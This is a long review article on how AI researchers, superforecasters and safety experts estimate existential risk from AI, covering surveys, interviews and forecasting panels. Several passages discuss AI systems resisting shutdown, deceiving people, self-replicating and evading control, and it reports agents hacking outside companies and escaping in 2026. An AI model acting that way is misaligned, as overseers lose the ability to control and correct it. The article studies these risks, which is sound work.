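Before a public event on existential risk from AI, the Harvard audience's median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was between 40 and 60 per cent, and the mean was 50.5. The audience was about twice as pessimistic as the 59 safety leaders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the AI Impacts figures mainly to who chose to attend, but also to changes in wording and the gap of at least two years between the surveys. The organisers had added a phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which may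 have led some people to imagine a world without any safety work.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of them when SMARTmania reported on the project. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found its subjects through personal contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample.

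### Smaller polls and the gap since summer 2026

The AAAI surveyed 475 of its members, and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI methods would produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues also report that 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Sceptics can cite the first figure against the premise that very capable AI is coming, but it only partly supports them, because a researcher may think that today's methods will fail and that better ones will arrive in ten years. The members also answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed.

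*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years and, for 18 of them, put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent or more if current trends continue. They thought that practical countermeasures would help, but still put every risk above 5 per cent and several above 10, including dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and unemployment and inequality.

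These figures sound worse than any p(doom) in the AI Impacts surveys, mainly because the threshold for catastrophe is lower. A loss of more than $100 billion counts, as does the death of more than a million people. A bad financial crash could cause the first, and neither comes close to extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower. Still, experts who go through a long list item by item probably give each risk a substantial probability without considering what the total would be.

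All of these results may be out of date. The answers to the fourth AI Impacts survey were 21 months old when they were published. According to Portfolio, the survey team warns that the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their staff now publish less at the venues the team draws its sample from. Most of the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work at those companies. No large survey of AI researchers conducted since OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in the summer of 2026 appears to have published results.

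There is a small one. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives these results:

- 22.3 per cent thought that AGI already existed, and 52.4 per cent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.
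- 26.2 per cent thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help.
- 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 per cent not at all.
- 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad.

Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), apparently writing about the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent preferred a slower pace, so support for slowing down may have grown since. But the questions differ, and even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points.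 Most of the 103 respondents also saw the main danger in what people would do with AI, as UCL's respondents had two years earlier.

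## Interviews and belief studies on why researchers disagree

Someone who answers "5 per cent" in a survey about AI catastrophe may have studied the argument for years or may never have heard it. A few people have tried to find out why researchers give the answers they do, by interviewing them at length or asking them about particular objections. The evidence that sceptics disagree simply because they haven't come across the arguments is weaker than it looks.

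### Interviews from before ChatGPT

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML and the other five on recommendation. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to Gates's *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*. The answers are now dated, because ChatGPT came out later that year and changed what many people thought AI could do.

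Gates asked the researchers when they expected AGI, without defining the term precisely. Three quarters said at some point that it would eventually be developed. Within that group, 32 per cent expected it within 50 years and 40 per cent in 50 to 200 years, though some people gave more than one answer. Another 22 per cent of the interviewees said never, most often because they did not think the AI of the time would lead to it. These views were not very firm, as nine of the 30 people who ruled AGI out at some point in the interview also gave a date for it.

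Gates also put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was a version of instrumental convergence, on which such systems will have a dangerous incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. Opinion was divided on both. The common objections to the alignment argument were that:

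- developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI
- people have alignment problems too, which puts some limit on how bad the AI version could be
- testing will catch faults before anyone releases a system
- designers will not choose an objective that leads to the problem
- alignment does not have to be perfect

The researchers' most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers would choose a training objective that created no incentive to avoid shutdown, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Seventeen of the researchers were more worried about misuse than about misaligned AI.

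Most of these objections are predictions about what developers will do. A researcher can accept that a badly chosen goal would be dangerous and still expect competent developers to notice the problem in testing. MIRI distrusts such tests, so the two sides disagree about engineering as much as about intelligence.

The interviews seem to have changed some minds. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 of them (41 per cent) said yes. But Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially frustrated ones. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had changed their minds, the rate would be 25 per cent.

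Five to six months later, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said that the interview had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for a single conversation, but the project that had put the case to them also ran the follow-up, and a "lasting effect" does not necessarily mean greater worry. The study also had no comparison group that spent the hour talking about something else.

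### Optimists who knew the argument

In August and September 2019, AI Impacts interviewed four people who were relatively optimistic that AI would turn out safe: Paul Christiano, the safety researcher behind iterated amplification; Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University; and Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, then doctoral students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The interviewers asked whether it was valuable for people to put significant effort into reducing the risk from advanced AI. They had chosen the four for their optimism, so the interviews don't show how common that optimism was, but they do show why someone who knows the argument for AI risk well might still be optimistic.

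| Interviewee | Size of the danger | Is it worth working on? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation | Yes: a thousand people working for 20 years might halve the loss |
| Shah | About a 10% chance that AI working against people causes extinction, without extra effort by longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) | He was doing such work himself |
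| Gleave | About a 10% chance that the problem is as hard as MIRI thinks, and 20–30% that developers solve it by default | Yes: few people work on it, and the field neglects reliability |
| Hanson | No figure; human-level AI is probably a century or more away | For perhaps a hundred people, but not many more yet |

Paul Christiano is an optimist only relative to MIRI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he calls his estimate of a 10 per cent loss a made-up number, lower than anyone's at MIRI but higher than almost everyone else's. It covers only AI systems that aren't trying to do what their makers want. He also used the estimate to argue for safety work. If thorough preparation could cut the loss from 10 per cent to 5, and one extra researcher could contribute a thousandth of that improvement, that researcher would save one 20,000th of the future's expected value, which he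 thought was a good deal.

All of the optimists expected AI to improve gradually. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) identifies this as an important crux between them and MIRI. Shah gave it the most weight. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he argues that AI systems would fail in small ways before they failed catastrophically, and that developers would then fix the underlying cause. His example was fairness, which became a large research topic once people noticed AI systems were unfair. He expected any extinction caused by AI to involve deception, and he would have been very surprised if nobody had first caught an AI system deceiving people in a less disastrous setting.

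This reasoning depends on there being no sudden jump. In a later summary of the conversations, Shah recalls putting the chance of doom at 70 per cent if there were a jump, though with much less confidence than in his other numbers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies, which was roughly the sort of limited failure he had in mind. His argument now depends on whether AI companies fix the cause of that failure or only its symptoms.

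Shah also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they improved, because they would come to use human concepts such as objects, causes and deception. He doubted that an advanced system would divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence that serves it. In many classic arguments, a powerful optimiser is given the wrong goal, but training seemed to him to produce a collection of rules of thumb that tend to earn reward. This made him less confident in the arguments, though he did not claim that it made AI safer.

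Christiano relied on what he called "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. In his view, there may be no serious alignment problem. If there is one, developers may cope by trial and error, or researchers may work out a solution on paper beforehand, which he gave at least a one in three chance. If they fail, people may decline to build the dangerous system, and even an unaligned AI might not be so bad. He noted that these chances are not independent, because a civilisation too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build the dangerous system anyway.

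He also argued, more abstractly, that few things can each destroy 10 per cent of the future's value, because a hundred of them would leave almost nothing (0.9^100 is about 1/38,000). This is weak as an argument about how likely disaster is. A commenter on Shah's summary compared it to falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the value the faller can still hope for lies in the cases where there is a net, but that does not make a net likely.

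Christiano also thought that clean algorithmic problems can usually either be solved in a reasonable time or be proved impossible, and that the failure to solve alignment so far therefore did not show that it was very hard. Shah agreed with most of what Christiano said but objected that alignment is not a clean problem, because nobody can state it without vague notions like "trying".

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave attached rough weights to his reasons:

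- 40 per cent: the traditional arguments are unconvincing
- 20 per cent: AI researchers will solve the problem naturally
- 20 per cent: they will take more interest when it is closer
- 10 per cent: MIRI's hard version of the problem is not compelling
- 10 per cent: better machine learning will make the problems easier

His main complaint about the traditional arguments was that they left a gap between a superintelligent AI having the wrong goals and everyone dying. The system would have to outsmart all of humanity working against it, not just one person, and it would start without property or legal protection. He still saw a need for caution, and gave a 60 to 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without additional safety efforts.

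Only Hanson thought that most of the effort should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that progress is not very "lumpy", meaning that it comes mostly from many small improvements rather than a few big steps. As evidence, he cited the best locomotives, which improved fairly smoothly, and academic papers, the most famous of which receive only a small share of all citations. With smooth progress, people would see the problem coming and could work on real designs. There would be good reason to prepare now if human-level AI instead arrived all at once, at an unpredictable moment some 200 years away on average, because there would be a half per cent chance of it next year. He compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war, and worried that decades of premature alarm would teach the public to ignore it.

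Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, thought that much of Hanson's disagreement came from his long timelines. This part of his position has held up least well, since the dates forecast in the AI Impacts surveys have moved much closer. Someone could accept everything Hanson said about waiting and still conclude that there is no longer reason to wait.

Bergal is struck by how few of the reasons given in the conversations were technical. Economists and sociologists might be better than safety researchers at judging whether developers fix faults properly and whether innovation comes in jumps. The optimists also said they did not understand MIRI's reasons well. Shah said he had no clear picture of why MIRI expected a sudden takeoff, and Christiano said very few machine learning researchers even understood MIRI's perspective. Hanson complained that MIRI's side had stopped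 engaging with its critics. If people this close to the subject could not reconstruct the other side's reasons, more reading would not necessarily have settled the disagreement.

### Field's survey

Field (2025) turned the objections from Gates's interviews into a questionnaire in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field used the language model Claude to extract the objections from 42 transcripts, then rewrote the top nine as statements, some favourable to safety concerns. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the questionnaire, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

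Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most invitations went to NeurIPS authors. Others went to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which supported the study and supplied most of the safety researchers in it. The paper gives average ratings for each group, but it gives the share who agreed only for the whole sample.

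| Statement (shortened) | All: agree | All: average | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
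| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off a badly behaved AI | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

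The safety column covers about seven people, since all nine of its averages are multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7 rounded, for instance). Field reports that safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of respondents, which fits 8 people out of 86 but no whole number out of 111. Seven or eight people, mostly from one fellowship, cannot represent safety researchers as a whole.

Field treats the 77 per cent in the last row as a consensus, but the statement is fairly easy to agree with. Since 43 per cent thought the risks overstated, at least 20 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

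Field infers two worldviews from the correlations between answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect drives for self-preservation and want researchers to be concerned. Respondents at the extremes did differ on whether people can always turn AI off, with an average of 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. But Field's network of beliefs includes correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in another. Many respondents probably held parts of both views, and Field doesn't report how many belonged to each camp.

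The survey also tested whether a text could change anyone's mind. Each participant read one of four short excerpts, assigned at random, and rated the nine statements again:

- *Myths and Moonshine*, by the AI scientist Stuart Russell, on alignment
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by Bill Joy, on the dangers of several technologies
- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid scenario of the near future
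- a *WIRED* article on malicious use of AI, as a baseline that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

Respondents liked Russell's excerpt best. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise could have been due to chance. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. A simpler explanation is that only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and they spent less than five minutes on it. An experiment that small might detect only a large effect.

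### Whether sceptics are uninformed

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the body of the paper shows that more had. Respondents chose between "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well", and 21 per cent is the share who picked one of the last two. Another 63 per cent picked one of the first two, and the remaining 16 per cent knew a little. So more than 37 per cent had heard of the idea, because some of the 63 per cent had heard of it too.

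People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI more capable than people, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

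The correlation accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the handful of safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. On whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.3 standard deviations below the whole sample. If they also averaged about 1.8 above it in familiarity, which is a guess, seven of them among 90 respondents would contribute 7 × 1.3 × 1.8 ÷ 90, or 0.18 of the 0.23 correlation. The gap over the off switch depends less on the safety researchers, since without them the 15 per cent would rise only to a little over 20 per cent. But the comparison would then rest on the answers of perhaps 15 or 20 people who knew the term.

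Even a solid correlation would not show which way the influence runs. People who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it than people who find the worry silly, and that difference would produce Field's pattern even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

The vocabulary is a problem too. "Instrumental convergence" and "coherent extrapolated volition" (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) are terms from one community, so knowing them may reflect whom someone talks to more than what they have thought about. In Field's own data, 51 per cent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63 per cent hardly knew the term for this idea, "instrumental convergence". Similarly, 43 per cent hardly knew the term "empirical risk minimization", a basic concept in machine learning theory that many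 of them presumably use at work without calling it that.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments might explain why some researchers dismiss AI safety, but it cannot explain the disagreement among people who work on it. Christiano, Shah and Gleave worked in the field and knew its literature, and still gave MIRI's view low odds. Hanson had been debating these arguments for more than a decade, first with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and was still the most sceptical of the four people AI Impacts interviewed.

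A public event at Harvard in March 2026 produced evidence on both sides, though its audience was self-selected. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and then discussed objections with a moderator. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some of the gap may be due to the passage of time, but people who think the danger is imaginary seldom attend talks about it.

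Within this audience, familiarity with the arguments did not predict concern beforehand. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because newcomers who found the subject silly would not have attended, and their absence could hide a real link between greater familiarity and greater concern.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 29 people raised their estimates after the event and 6 lowered them. The median went from about 50 to about 70 per cent, but the mean rose by only 6 points. Of the 15 people who had known little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. One would expect this pattern if the arguments persuade people who have not heard them before, but also if newcomers defer to a confident speaker. The audience did not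 hear a sceptic argue the opposite case at equal length, and nobody asked them again months later.

A better study could separate these explanations. The organisers would recruit a random sample of machine learning researchers, pay them well enough that most took part, and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would spend several hours on the best case for existential risk, another on the best case against it, and the third on unrelated technical material. The organisers would test understanding in plain language, without the community's terms, and ask for opinions before, just afterwards and six months later.

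If ignorance causes scepticism, researchers who study the case for the risk should become more worried than those given unrelated material, and stay more worried. If the case against the risk moves people equally far the other way, the study has measured persuasion rather than a gap in knowledge. If worry leads people to read about the risk, assigned reading should change their views little, and a study following new doctoral students for a few years should find that worry usually came before the reading. If Field's result mostly reflected knowledge of vocabulary, sceptics should do about as well as everyone else on the plain-language test.

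## Forecasting panels that bring sceptics and worried experts together

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, has paid sceptics and worried experts to argue with each other for weeks. No one seems to have run a randomised study in which researchers spend hours on the case for or against existential risk, but these debates come fairly close.

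A forecasting panel has several advantages over a survey. The organisers define each event and set a deadline, so two people who give different numbers disagree about the same thing. Participants write down their reasons, which others can challenge, and may also have to explain the opposing view to someone who holds it. Some questions are settled within a few years, so the organisers can score the forecasts. But panels are small and the organisers choose the members, so a panel's median is a poor guide to how common a view is among AI researchers.

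### The 2022 tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, in this case mostly on geopolitical questions. The experts included AI researchers, biologists and people who study existential risk in general, so many of them had no special knowledge of AI.

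Participants deliberated in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes teams competing for money. The organisers intended the experts to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters to contribute forecasting skill, so that together they would agree on an estimate of each danger.

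For AI, they ended up far apart. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for nuclear war and engineered diseases, though by a smaller factor, so part of the gap may come from a general difference between people who study disasters and people who don't. Press reports sometimes omit the disagreement. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the tournament's estimate as "near 3 per cent", which is only one group's figure.

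### How the short-range AI questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute first scored the tournament's forecasts when 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
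|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters had predicted 2035 and the experts 2030.

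The experts gave the four outcomes in the table between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Someone who started out trusting both groups equally should now favour the experts on AI progress, probably by roughly the ratio a single question would give, perhaps 3 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the outcomes to be independent, and they are far from independent because one wave of better language models produced all of them.

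The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on green technology, though, which both groups expected to advance faster than it did. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were nearly equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

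### Eight weeks of argument

Alexander suspected that the tournament changed so few minds because many participants had barely met the arguments about AI extinction, and a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other topics was not enough to absorb them. Another critic, who had taken part, noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next project partly to test these complaints. This adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, ran in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024.

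The organisers recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent and had given good reasons for it. The eleven members of the "concerned" camp were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project. The organisers expected this camp to give probabilities above 10 per cent, so the gap between the camps was large by design.

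The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI might transform the world, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, during which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

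Both camps forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Unlike the AI Impacts question, this definition leaves out permanent disempowerment.

| Camp | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
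|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The forecasts in the table changed only slightly, and little of that change came from debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics became more worried and four became less worried.

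Ignorance is a poor explanation for the views of these sceptics, at least. After putting in two working weeks, they could list most of the concerned camp's main arguments, including instrumental convergence and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned camp's own list, which was that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

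That omission is revealing because the sceptics' favourite argument was the reverse, that many things must go wrong before everyone dies. The same arithmetic gives opposite results depending on which outcome one treats as the default. If extinction requires five independent steps with a 50 per cent chance each, its probability is about 3 per cent, but if survival requires five such steps, the probability of extinction is about 97 per cent.

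The camps also agreed on more than their medians suggest. Both were confident that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in over 95 per cent of economically relevant domains (the medians were 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned camp). They also put similar odds on AI causing extinction, halving the population or making human life miserable within the next thousand years (30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 for the concerned). They disagreed about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics therefore accepted that very capable AI is coming, but most thought it would take centuries to end human control. Several sceptics considered even a 1 per cent risk far too high.

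### Looking for a crux

The most original part of the project was a search for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. For 33 of them, everyone spent about ten minutes estimating how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about an hour on each of four questions.

A good crux has to be reasonably likely and has to change someone's forecast. The two requirements pull against each other because a coherent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probability. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* the crux, then

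P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*).

Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will push their estimate above 1 per cent. If they thought such a rise was more likely than that, their current estimate would already have to be higher than 0.1 per cent.

Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Of the questions the panel considered, this one would do the most to bring the camps together. Two participants, under the invented names Blake and Yael, illustrate how the answer should change each camp's views.

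| | Forecast now | Chance that the answer is yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Yael's numbers are coherent, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 is 22.9. If METR finds the abilities, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes, so the two end up further apart. They come closer only if METR doesn't find the abilities.

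Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the expected gap using the geometric mean of the odds that Blake (15 to 85) and Yael (31.5 to 68.5) give for a "yes", which corresponds to a probability of about 22.2 per cent. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. They report a slightly larger reduction, to 21.48 points or 5.35 per cent of the gap, possibly because they score cruxes on a logarithmic scale. By either figure, about 95 per cent of this pair's disagreement would remain, on average, after resolving the best question that 22 people found in two months.

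A "yes" to the METR question would have changed Blake's forecast unusually little. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but gave a "yes" only a 1 per cent chance. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 was something like such a demonstration, but it does not by itself answer the METR question, because a "yes" requires all three abilities.

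Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much each camp expected to learn from them. For both camps, the top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more by 2030. The concerned camp's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Rohin Shah, would say that their p(doom) had halved. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not change. These questions show whom each camp trusts, but they are disappointing as cruxes because they don't identify what evidence would persuade those people.

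Several popular topics did not matter to the median members of either camp. Neither annual American growth of 4 per cent until 2030 nor a law requiring tests before AI systems are released would change their forecasts. The sceptics also did not expect AI to be less capable in every area. They gave higher odds than the concerned camp to AI writing code (70 against 65 per cent) and solving new mathematical problems (20 against 10 per cent).

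Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one short-term crux could explain about 5 to 10 per cent of the disagreement. They did not ask what would happen if several came true together, so a combination might explain more. They suspect that much of the rest comes from broader habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned camp started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

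### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has run a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It sends monthly questions to more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, as well as to about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the American public. Panellists debate much less than in the adversarial collaboration, but they write out their reasons, and the institute can track how the same people's views change.

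*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and about half to the uncertainty each expert expresses about their own answer. Even if the experts agreed completely, they could therefore still be quite unsure what will happen.

The superforecasters have changed their minds about the pace of AI since 2022. In the survey of April and May 2026, half of them expected that artificial general intelligence, if it came before 2100, would arrive by 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The institute required such a system to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters also gave an earlier date than the experts for when AI would reliably complete programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

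Even these revised forecasts may be too slow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and superforecaster predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks that take people about three and a half hours, with 80 per cent success. The best model's figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

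In late spring 2026, LEAP asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Insider.gr, a Greek news site drawing on a Bloomberg report, gives the medians:

| By the end of | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

When the institute told panellists to assume rapid AI progress, both groups' probabilities roughly doubled. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a catastrophe of this size by 2100 a 12 per cent chance and superforecasters gave it 2.13 per cent, so the two groups now look much closer. But LEAP's experts are different people, many of them economists or policy researchers, and were not chosen for their interest in existential risk, so the narrower gap doesn't mean that anyone was persuaded. The superforecasters' figure has barely moved, although they now expect powerful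 AI as early as the experts do, so a belief that AI will arrive later no longer explains why they are less worried about mass death.

They do not think AI is harmless either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70 per cent, and the median expert put it at 62 per cent.

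### A disputed question about scenarios

One LEAP question drew a serious objection in November 2025. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and the institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that even the "slow" scenario was quite ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less progress than this had no option to choose, and the list of scenarios might have nudged everyone towards forecasting faster progress.

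The post also criticised the institute for reporting the panellists' answers as probabilities. Panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, which can differ from the scenario's chance of being the one most chosen. Suppose that a panellist sees a 40 per cent chance of rapid progress and is sure that everyone will recognise it if it comes. The panellist then expects the share of votes for "rapid" to be either 100 per cent or zero, and might enter 40, the probability-weighted average, or zero, the likelier result. Only 40 would match the panellist's probability of rapid progress.

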